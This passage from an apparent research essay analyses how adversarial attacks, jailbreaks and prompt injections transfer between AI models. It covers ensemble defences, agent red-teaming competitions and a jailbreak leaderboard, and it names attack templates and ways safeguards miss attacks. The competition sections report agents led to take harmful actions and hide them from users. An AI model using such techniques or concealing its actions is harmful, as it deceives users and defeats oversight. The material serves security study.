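The attack can also raise the loss for the correct label, but it can't raise it by the maximum amount in both networks unless their gradients point the same way. If the angle between the gradients is θ, the best compromise is the direction halfway between them, whose cosine with each gradient is cos(θ/2). The loss for the correct label therefore rises by no more than about εB · cos(θ/2) in at least one network. Both estimates treat the loss as linear, and smoothness limits the resulting error to βε² in total.

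An attack can thus fool both networks only if at least one of them already had a fairly high loss for the correct label. In a well-trained network, few images have such a loss. The probability of transfer is therefore at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either network gives the chosen label before the attack. S is the highest cosine between their gradients at any input, and the square root equals cos(θ/2). The limit applies only when the denominator is positive.

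Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 5, ε is 1, B is 2 and β is 0.5. If the gradients are perfectly aligned, the denominator is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5, and at most 40% of attacks can transfer. If they are never closer than perpendicular, the denominator is about 1.09 and the limit falls to 18%. But if β is 1.5, the limit for perpendicular gradients is over 200%, which gives no information because a transfer rate can't exceed 100%. Perpendicular gradients therefore guarantee low transfer only if the networks are also smooth and the perturbation is small.

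A second theorem gives a lower limit. For an attack that always succeeds on the source F, the probability that it also succeeds on the target G is at least

1 − (η_F + η_G) − (ε + c_F)/(ε + c_G) − (ε/(ε + c_G)) · √(2 − 2S′)

The networks' ordinary error rates are η_F and η_G, and S′ is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input. The terms c_F and c_G measure how far the loss for the chosen label has to fall in each network, relative to the length of that network's gradient and adjusted for β. As the gradients become more alike, the last term shrinks and the guaranteed transfer rises.

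However, the lower limit is very weak. If F and G are the same network, every successful attack must transfer, but c_F can't be smaller than c_G then, so the first fraction is at least 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that more similar gradients raise the limit. Neither theorem strictly applies to networks that are linear within regions, because their gradients jump at the borders between regions and no finite β describes them.

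The theorems also explain an apparent conflict with the finding of Zhang, Hu and colleagues that smoother source networks often produce attacks that transfer better. Smoothness brings the two limits closer together, so gradient similarity predicts transfer more accurately. An attack on a smooth network should transfer well to a network with similar gradients and poorly to one with perpendicular gradients. For rough networks, the cosine between their gradients at the original image is a much weaker predictor of where the attack will end up.

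### Ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

*TRS* adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of members' gradients. Without the absolute value, training would push the gradients in opposite directions, and a change that helped one member would harm the other. The second penalty is the length of the members' gradients, used as a practical substitute for smoothness. Training searches the neighbourhood of each training image for the point where the gradients are longest and penalizes them there, because a penalty at the image alone would smooth only a tiny region.

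The strongest rival method was DVERGE, published in 2020 by Huanrui Yang and colleagues. It tries to give each member different non-robust features by finding patterns that mislead one member and training the others to classify images correctly despite them. *TRS* describes this as essentially a form of adversarial training.

The researchers attacked ensembles of each kind with full access to their weights. These are the percentages of attacked MNIST digits that the ensembles still classified correctly, with the maximum change to each pixel given as a share of the full brightness range:

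| Training method | One step, 10% | 50 steps, 10% | 50 steps, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty and gradient length at the training image | 91.2 | 73.4 | 30.2 |
| DVERGE | 95.8 | 69.2 | 28.8 |
| TRS | 95.6 | 93.0 | 85.1 |

Reducing only the cosine between the networks' gradients gave no protection against the 50-step attack. GAL, an earlier method with a similar penalty, also failed to reduce transfer between its members. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two networks have different weaknesses. It is even weaker evidence if the networks were trained to have a low cosine, because training can reduce the cosine on the training images without moving the decision boundaries apart.

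Both DVERGE and TRS reduced transfer between members. Strong attacks built on one member could still fool that member, but they rarely fooled the others. The two methods differed most when perturbations were large. In one test, the attackers had no access to the ensemble and built attacks on three ordinary ensembles instead. They had 18 attempts at each image and needed only one to succeed. When each pixel could change by 40% of the brightness range, TRS still classified over 85% of digits correctly, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 6%, TRS scored over 25% and every other method scored below 6%.

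TRS shows that training can reduce transfer, but these results don't show how much of the protection comes from making the members different. The smoothness penalty, which discourages long gradients, also makes each member harder to fool, whatever the other members are like. In a table of transfer rates, this effect would appear as lower fragility for every target, and only the rest of the change would appear in the pair terms. In separate tests, both penalties contributed to the ensemble's robustness, but the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more.

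The protection also depended on the type of attack. One attack balances success against the total size of the change, with no fixed limit per pixel. TRS classified 23.3% of digits correctly against this attack at one setting and 1.4% at a stronger one, while DVERGE scored 0.0% at both. So low transfer under one kind of attack doesn't mean the members share no weakness.

### The effect on accuracy

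Making networks less alike could make them less accurate. If they all rely on the same non-robust features because those features help predict the label, stopping some networks from using them removes useful information. *TRS* reports that its ensembles lost a negligible amount of accuracy on unaltered images. The results on digits support this, since the ensemble classified 98.1% correctly even under the weakest attack in the study, and presumably at least as many without an attack. But digits are easy to recognize from their shapes alone, so losing faint patterns should reduce accuracy only slightly. The reduction could be larger for photographs, where such patterns carry more information.

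Another theorem in the paper shows that two accurate classifiers must share most attacks if attacked inputs are statistically close to ordinary ones. Suppose the classifiers choose between two labels, and each is wrong on at most a share e of ordinary inputs. They can then disagree on at most 2e of those inputs. If attacked inputs are statistically similar, the classifiers must nearly always agree on them too, so when an attack fools one, it usually fools the other. The paper measures the difference between attacked and ordinary inputs by ρ, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If an attack fails on the source at most a share δ of the time, it fails on the target at most δ + 2e + ρ of the time.

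For example, if both classifiers err on 2% of inputs, the attack always works on the source and ρ is 5%, the attack must work on the target at least 91% of the time. Diversity training could lower this figure only by making the classifiers less accurate. But most adversarial perturbations add patterns that hardly ever occur in ordinary images, so ρ is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful lower bound on transfer. Two classifiers can then respond differently to attacked images and still agree on nearly all ordinary ones, so lower transfer doesn't require lower accuracy.

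## Evidence from red-teaming competitions

People can write attacks by hand without a model's weights, which gradient-based searches require, so they can use any model as a source, including the most robust commercial ones. In a red-teaming competition, entrants try to make AI systems misbehave and win prizes for successful attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, has hosted several such competitions on AI agents. After two of them in 2025, the organizers replayed a sample of the successful attacks on other models.

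### The spring 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, a set of simulated tools and some rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that was allowed to look up only the current patient's records, and entrants had to make it disclose someone else's. Across all scenarios, entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

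Entrants could attack the agent directly as its user, as in a jailbreak, or indirectly by planting a prompt injection in material the agent read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The published transfer rates combine the two kinds, so they don't show which kind transfers better.

For the replay, the organizers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and took up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios, so the models must have contributed nearly equal numbers. The organizers then tried the attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

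Zou, Lin and colleagues report three patterns. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best. Fragile models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, failed under attacks from many different sources. Attacks also tended to transfer between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

In the log-odds model of a transfer table, attack strength would explain why attacks from robust sources transfer better, and target fragility would explain why weak targets fail more often. Only the similarity between models from one developer requires a pair term. The paper infers this similarity from high transfer rates, without subtracting what attack strength and target fragility would predict. Attacks built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked well on many models, so a high rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is partly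 expected. But the Claude models were the hardest to attack in the competition, so a high rate between two of them is more surprising than the same rate on a fragile target.

### The late 2025 competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition in the last quarter of 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. All the attacks were prompt injections. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as e-mail or a shop's database, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen.

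To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave the user unaware. A program checked for the action, and a language model judged concealment from the agent's final reply. By this standard, 0.5% of attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable.

The concealment rule widens the gap between these two models. Of the attacks that made Gemini take the harmful action, about 53% also passed the check on its reply, compared with 24% for Opus. Gemini therefore took the action in about 16% of attempts and Opus in about 2%. This made Gemini about 8 times as likely to take the harmful action, but 17 times as likely to fail by the competition's standard. Similarly, a replayed attack that makes the target take the harmful action still counts as a failure to transfer if the reply reveals the action.

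The organizers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed these attacks on the 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four models can't process images, so the organizers tested them only on the 2,449 attacks that don't require images. The sample was spread much less evenly across source models than in the spring competition, with 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

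### A close look at the late 2025 matrix

These are some of the transfer rates that Dziemian and colleagues report:

| Source | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

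The top row has the highest transfer rates and the fewest attacks. With 44 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 58% for a rate of 44%, and from about 67% to 90% for a rate of 81%. The lowest rate, 44%, probably comes from one of the models that faced fewer attacks, since 19 successes out of 44 would be 43% and 20 would be 45%. Its interval may therefore be wider.

These intervals are also valid only if the 44 attacks are independent, which is doubtful. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of activity in the competition, so several of the 44 may be variations on one person's idea.

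In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for the company, Dziemian (2026) writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything". The matrix supports a weaker claim. At least one model withstood 56% of the Opus attacks it faced, so fewer than half of those attacks can have beaten every other model in the replay. An attacker with several of these attacks would do better than an attacker with one.

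Gemini 3 Pro's result is more informative than those of fragile models. Qwen3 VL failed on 53% of all the replayed attacks, so its failure on most of the Opus attacks is unsurprising. Gemini 3 Pro failed on only 16% of all the replayed attacks but on at least 44% of those from Opus, which is about four times the odds of failure. No entrant attacked Gemini 3 Pro during the competition, so nobody could have adjusted an attack to it. Something in the Opus attacks evidently works on models from different developers.

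At the other end of the matrix, the 0% transfer rate for Qwen's attacks on Opus is lower than a simple calculation predicts. If two models face the same attacks, the ratio between the transfer rates in the two directions equals the ratio between the models' failure rates. No model failed more than 8.5% of the time in the competition, and Opus failed 0.5% of the time, so the ratio for Qwen and Opus could be at most 17. Since at least 44% of Opus's attacks beat Qwen, at least 2.6% of Qwen's 276 attacks, or about seven, should have beaten Opus. The published figure of 0% means that at most one did.

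The likely explanation is that the two models did not face the same attacks. A simple injection was often enough to beat Qwen, so people had little reason to try a sophisticated one. Dziemian and colleagues also think attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies. The organizers' limit of nine attacks per scenario may have changed the figures too, so the estimate of seven is rough. But the 0% probably reflects what people chose to try on Qwen as well as what the two models have in common.

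### Templates that worked on many models

Some successful attacks were nearly identical texts that people had used in several scenarios with small changes. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks whose lists had a cosine above 0.8, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios. These are the five they found, described only in general terms:

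| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the conversation as a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| Announces a new set of official rules | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Sets out its own rules in eye-catching formatting | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Assigns the agent a mode of behaviour | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Starts with harmless text | 19 | 3 | 9 |

The organizers conclude from the simulation template that the vulnerability lies in something common to major language models, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. The template worked on nine models in 21 scenarios, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. However, the table counts successes during the competition, when people could reword an attack for each model, so it doesn't show how many models any single wording beat.

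Four of the five templates came from one person each. An entrant who found a template that worked on one model could try it on others, so the number of models it worked on partly reflects that person's persistence. Nine people used the template that starts with harmless text. If they discovered it independently, that would be stronger evidence of a common weakness, but the organizers note that entrants may have known the same techniques beforehand.

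The five groups contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of even the smaller replay sample. Most attacks in the spring competition were also closely tailored to one model and one scenario. One exception was a template with a blank for the harmful request. It worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The rates on the Gemini models could be similar because Google's models share a particular weakness, or because the three models are about equally easy to attack overall.

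### A common weakness or a ranking

Both teams infer from the transfer rates that the models share fundamental weaknesses. Zou, Lin and colleagues warn of "correlated failures across different AI systems". Dziemian and colleagues argue that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the data from the late 2025 competition, is more cautious. It writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the templates "potentially" exploit shared weaknesses.

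A simple ranking of attacks by strength and models by robustness can produce the same gradient. Suppose people try 1,000 attacks on three models, and an attack succeeds whenever it is strong enough for the model. 600 attacks beat only the fragile model, 300 beat the fragile and the middling one, and 100 beat all three. The transfer rates are then:

| Source | Robust target | Middling target | Fragile target |
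|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | – | 100% | 100% |
| Middling | 25% | – | 100% |
| Fragile | 10% | 40% | – |

Attacks that succeed against the robust model transfer to all the others, but attacks that succeed against the fragile model rarely work on the robust one. This asymmetry arises even though no two of these models have a special connection, so the asymmetry in the two competitions' transfer matrices is not evidence that particular pairs of models share vulnerabilities.

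A ranking doesn't rule out a weakness common to all the models either. The table would look the same whether the 100 strongest attacks exploit a flaw that every model has, or the fragile model follows nearly any planted instruction and the robust one has a single narrow flaw that those attacks happen to hit. Opus's attacks succeeded at a high rate on Gemini 3 Pro, which favours a common flaw because Gemini 3 Pro resisted most of the other attacks.

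The real matrix may not fit a strict ranking. If models differed only in robustness, every attack would work at least as often on a weaker model as on Opus. When the organizers reran the attacks found against Opus, at least 50% worked on Opus, while the lowest rate on another model was 44%. Some of these attacks may exploit something particular to Opus, but with so few attacks the gap could easily be due to chance.

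### Do models from one developer share weaknesses?

Pairs of models from the same developer offer the clearest test, because under a ranking, transfer between them should depend only on the source's strength and the target's fragility. The late 2025 matrix has twelve such cells, not counting reruns. Six are between Claude models, two between GPT models and two between Amazon's Nova models. The other two are from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and from one version of Kimi K2 to the other.

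Attacks that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time, compared with at most 5% for attacks that had worked on GPT-5. This might show a weakness common to the two Claude models. But Sonnet was also one of the most robust models in the competition, so the attacks that worked on it may simply be stronger.

Comparing the same two sets of attacks on GPT-5.1 would test whether Sonnet's are simply stronger. If they are, their odds of success should be at least twice those of GPT-5's attacks there too. If GPT-5's attacks do equally well or better, strength cannot explain Sonnet's advantage on Opus, and each developer's models are especially vulnerable to attacks from their own family.

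This single comparison would be imprecise. Success rates of 10% for Sonnet and 5% for GPT-5 mean about 15 and 8 successes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5 for the odds ratio. A better analysis would fit a model of attack strength and target fragility to the whole matrix and check whether the twelve same-developer cells are higher than the model predicts. Dziemian and colleagues do not report such a test.

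Some results suggest that having the same developer is not enough for models to share vulnerabilities. Attacks developed against Sonnet were the only ones from another model that succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time, so those developed against Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from the same generation, succeeded at most 10% of the time. Replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which shows how much robustness can change between a developer's model generations.

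A test with a single fixed attack shows an even larger difference. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, tried one planted message on 11 models in 949 episodes each (*Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, 2026). The message succeeded 17.9% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.9% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and never on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These three models may still share other weaknesses that a stronger attack would exploit. But an attacker who tested this message only on V4 Flash would learn little about its chances on the other two.

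### What could distort the transfer rates

The organizers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded on some model, which raises every target's failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 8.5% of attempts during the competition but on 45% of the replayed attacks. Opus's rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, or about 67 successful attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had first succeeded on Opus worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67. Attacks that had first succeeded on other models therefore worked on Opus at most 1.7% of the time (45 of 2,635).

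Because most of the sampled attacks came from fragile models, these averages depend heavily on weaker attacks. Giving every source model equal weight would raise the average for most targets. The averages are useful for ranking the models, but they don't estimate how often a typical attacker would succeed.

Entrants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and randomized which one each person saw first, so entrants' opinions of a brand should have had little influence, but hiding the names did not prevent them from reusing attacks.

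A related problem is that repeated texts were deleted only within the same combination of model and scenario. If an entrant beat two models with an identical injection, that injection could enter the sample as an attack on each. Its success on both would then count as transfer in both directions, even though the entrant had already selected it for beating both.

Luck in the original attempts makes transfer look weaker. The organizers ran each attack once per model, and many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against. The success rates of these reruns were at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, similar to those for several less robust models. The transfer rates should be compared with these rerun rates, not with 100%.

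In the spring competition, many attacks took several messages, which complicates the replay. The organizers kept the earlier part of the conversation, including the source model's replies, and let the target model answer only the end. If the source had already begun to comply, the target received a conversation in which the agent seemed to have agreed, which could make an attack work on a model that would have refused at the start. The source's replies could also make an attack fail if they were out of character for the target. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly warns that replaying a recorded task on a different model in Gray Swan's automated tests can produce unexpected behaviour.

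Mistakes by the judge can look like a weakness that every model has. In one scenario from the spring competition, an agent was told not to speak French, and an entrant got it to repeat "week-end", a French word, 100 times. The automated judge accepted this as a violation. Almost any model would probably comply, so the attack would transfer widely without revealing a security flaw. The stricter judge presumably removed some of these cases before the replay, but Zou, Lin and colleagues don't say how many were left.

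The late 2025 results also come from models tested without the extra classifiers that products often use to block suspicious inputs or outputs, because the organizers had asked developers to switch these off. An attack that transfers between two such models could therefore fail on a product built with one of them.

### Later rounds in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, lists further rounds in the first quarter of that year and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest, then under way, on prompt injection against the software that companies use to run their agents.

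Since then, developers have mostly quoted Gray Swan's success rates for attacks on individual models, which don't show whether the same attacks work on different models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

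Transfer from more robust models is harder to measure because fewer attacks succeed and can be replayed on other models. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced only 44 successful attacks. If attacks succeeded a quarter as often on a newer model, the same number of attempts would produce about 11. A transfer rate of 44% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 70%, too wide to distinguish a weakness common to two models from the general strength of the attacks. To measure the weaknesses that the most robust models share, later competitions would need many more attempts on those models or would have to combine results from several rounds.

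## The same attack or the same kind of attack

The organizers of the red-teaming competitions replayed attacks word for word on other models. An attacker whose prompt fails on a new model is more likely to reword it and try again. Both methods test whether two models share a weakness, but their results can differ greatly, because a model may resist one wording of an attack and still be vulnerable to the same idea in different words.

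### Four levels of sharing

Two models can fall to the same attack in at least four senses, depending on how much the attacker may change between one model and the next:

| What defeats both models | What stays the same | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| An exact input | Every word or pixel | Nothing |
| A template | Most of the text | The harmful request and a few details |
| A technique | The idea, such as role play or encoding | All the wording |
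| A search procedure | The program or working method | Everything about the finished attack |

In exact-attack transfer, the same input works on more than one model without changes. Models can also be susceptible to the same technique or search procedure, even when the inputs differ. Templates fall between these two cases, as when entrants in the late 2025 competition reused them on several models with small edits.

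If one input defeats both models, so do the template, technique and procedure behind it. For the same effort, success rates can therefore only rise as the attacker is allowed to change more of the attack, but success becomes weaker evidence that the models share a particular flaw. If the same 300 words defeat two models, both probably react to something specific in those words. But a program that tries thousands of prompts may find one for each model even if the models share no particular flaw. Techniques also differ in how well they carry over, as the contrast between persona and cipher attacks showed.

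Image jailbreaks are an extreme case. Schaeffer and colleagues' search found a working image for every model they attacked, but those images almost never worked on other models. Together, these results suggest that an attacker with access to the weights can steer any of these models through its image input, but needs a different image for each. The models' weaknesses would seem unrelated if we looked only at the transfer rate, or identical if we looked only at the search's success.

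### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the same collection of jailbreaks on leading commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe assembling the jailbreaks from 67 building blocks. Twenty-three carry the harmful request and can work alone, and 21 add something to it, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

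The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 without tailoring them to any one model. Each combination is a template in which only the harmful request changes.

Most of the building blocks come from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but the team usually rewrote them rather than copying them. Companies patch attacks that circulate widely, so the team expected exact copies to do poorly but the same mechanisms to still work in new wording.

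Timm and colleagues don't report a comparison of copied and rewritten attacks, but pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 fits their expectation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. An exact-attack test using the reported prompts after the fixes would presumably have found little, even though the same testers could probably have broken the model again.

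This is also a reason to test more than the original text when someone reports a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US agencies reproduce the attack and variants of it, and try them on models from across the industry.

For the leaderboard, the team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team first tested every combination on 8 requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of these were tested on 24 more, and only those that passed both rounds were run on the full set. For an attempt to count as a success, three automated graders had to agree that the reply complied, addressed the request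 and contained enough of the harmful content.

These are the numbers of universal jailbreaks found:

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert combinations (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The attacks caused the successes. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

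### What Grok and Gemini have in common

Timm and colleagues don't report how many combinations worked on both Grok and Gemini, but the expert counts give a minimum. Both models received the same 500 combinations, so at least 385 + 231 − 500 = 116 worked on both, though possibly in different domains. Template transfer was therefore at least 50% from Gemini to Grok (116 of 231) and at least 30% from Grok to Gemini (116 of 385).

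This proves that many fixed templates work on both models, but not that the models' weaknesses are related. If the models failed independently, about 178 of the 500 combinations would work on both, well above the minimum of 116. The overlap among the random combinations would be more informative, because independence predicts only about one. If most of the 18 that worked on Gemini also worked on Grok, the two models' failures would be strongly related, though the reason might be that some combinations are stronger than others against any model.

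The 385 expert jailbreaks are not 385 separate weaknesses either, since many of them use the same building blocks. Timm and colleagues allow for this when they estimate how much an attacker would have to spend. For each pair of jailbreaks, they divide the number of building blocks found in both by the number found in either, after setting aside any blocks that every combination contains. If n equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap by the same fraction ρ, their formula for the effective number of distinct jailbreaks reduces to

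n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they have nothing in common, about 1.8 (10/5.5) if every pair overlaps by half, and one if they are all built from identical blocks. The same correction would be useful in transfer studies, where 50 transferred prompts may be 50 versions of one idea.

The team also used the random combinations to test individual techniques, by comparing the success rates of combinations with and without each building block. It gives examples of three blocks that raised success on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, and three whose effects varied between models and domains. So at least some techniques work against both models, whatever text surrounds them.

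Expert guidance seems to have made attacks on existing weak points more effective. Random and expert combinations tended to do best on the same models and domains. Their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two models with the five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert did not uncover different kinds of vulnerability. The correlation supports this only weakly, because different techniques could produce the same ranking.

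### What the zeros mean

No combination qualified as a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by this standard transfer to either of them would have been zero from any source, not just from Grok or Gemini. The result shows that the two models are robust to this set of attacks, but it does not show whether their remaining weaknesses resemble those of Grok or Gemini.

Some combinations in the collection may still work. When none work in a random sample of 1,000, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the sample represents all 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team estimates that finding a working combination by its method would cost an attacker more than $14,200 per domain, compared with an average of $58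 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

The graders may also have missed some successes, since they missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks identified by human labels. If they missed them evenly, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. However, people read 200 replies to attacks on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and counted no successful jailbreaks after a second review. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between the two pairs of models.

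The zero for Claude Fable 5 is especially hard to interpret because, when the team sent its requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's filters blocked all of them before the model could answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for selected partners, but adds safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The zero is a result for the whole system, and the model inside it might be vulnerable to some of the same techniques as Grok.

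The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat better evidence about the model itself. Filters blocked at most 3% of the plain chemical requests and 11% of the plain explosives requests, so the model received most of them and still gave no harmful answer. But OpenAI also uses monitors that can stop an answer while the model is writing it, so refusal training may not be the only reason for the zero. In biology, filters blocked at least 80% of the plain requests to each of the four models, and random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them.

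The leaderboard's most important limit is that it leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. The UK institute's testers did adapt their attacks, and they had help that real attackers would lack, including the wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its safety monitor and live feedback from its classifiers. Their success doesn't contradict a zero on fixed combinations. Similarly, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although CNAS reports that the institute had found one within six hours in April 2026. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before the leaderboard test in late June, but testers could still use the same procedure to look for another.

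The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges, and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days, according to CNAS. Anthropic describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Its *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on June 30, 2026, says that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. The company said it had also just trained a classifier that blocked a narrower technique, reported by Amazon researchers, more than 99% of the time. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks later, so the leaderboard result reflects that fix.

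Models can rank differently under fixed and adaptive attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several turns of conversation on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally robust to single-message attacks, which succeeded 2.2% and 2.7% of the time. In longer conversations, the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. The success rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro but fell for three Amazon Nova models. Every model in the study was vulnerable to attacks in longer conversations, which succeeded at least 7.9% of the time.

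A skilled team can apply its working method to models from different developers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies) describes how a team of testers found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and on Anthropic's classifiers. In September, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attacker model trained against one frontier model also succeeded against six others that were not used in its training.

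### When one input has to defeat both models

Whether the same attack or the same kind of attack matters more depends on what the attacker has to do. Suppose two models read the same message, and a harmful action goes ahead only if both approve it. The attacker's method can find a message that defeats the first model for 90% of harmful requests, and it does equally well against the second. But only 10% of the messages that defeat the first model also defeat the second unchanged.

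An attacker who optimizes only against the first model will get past both models on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of requests. This is a lower bound on the danger, because an attacker who knows about both models can look for a message that defeats them together. The upper bound is the share of requests on which the method can defeat each model separately, since a message that defeats both also defeats each one. If those successes are independent, the upper bound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

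A transfer rate of 10% is therefore compatible with joint success anywhere from 9% to 81%. The image jailbreaks show that joint success can be near the top of such a range, because one image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all of them. A vote among those eight models would have given almost no extra protection against an attacker with access to all their weights. The right test of a voting system is to attack all its members at once and count the inputs that succeed on every member.

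A model protected by filters is a similar case, because one conversation has to get past every layer. OpenAI tested this on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, using the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. It solved 10.0% with the original safeguards on and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a different jailbreak might get past the improved safeguards.

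OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers miss different things. Two other layers, the checks on prompts and on answers, seem to often miss the same cases. OpenAI reports that in a set of difficult cybersecurity examples, the check on prompts missed 25.1% and the check on answers missed 20.2%. If their misses were unrelated, about 5% of the examples would get past both. The combined system missed 19.4%. If "combined" means that either check could flag an example, the check on prompts also missed nearly everything that the check on answers missed.

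In biology, the two checks missed 12.3% and 10.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the combined system would have missed about 1.3%, but it missed 5.2%. Some overlap is unsurprising because OpenAI uses a common monitoring system for prompts and answers.

### When the attacker can approach each model separately

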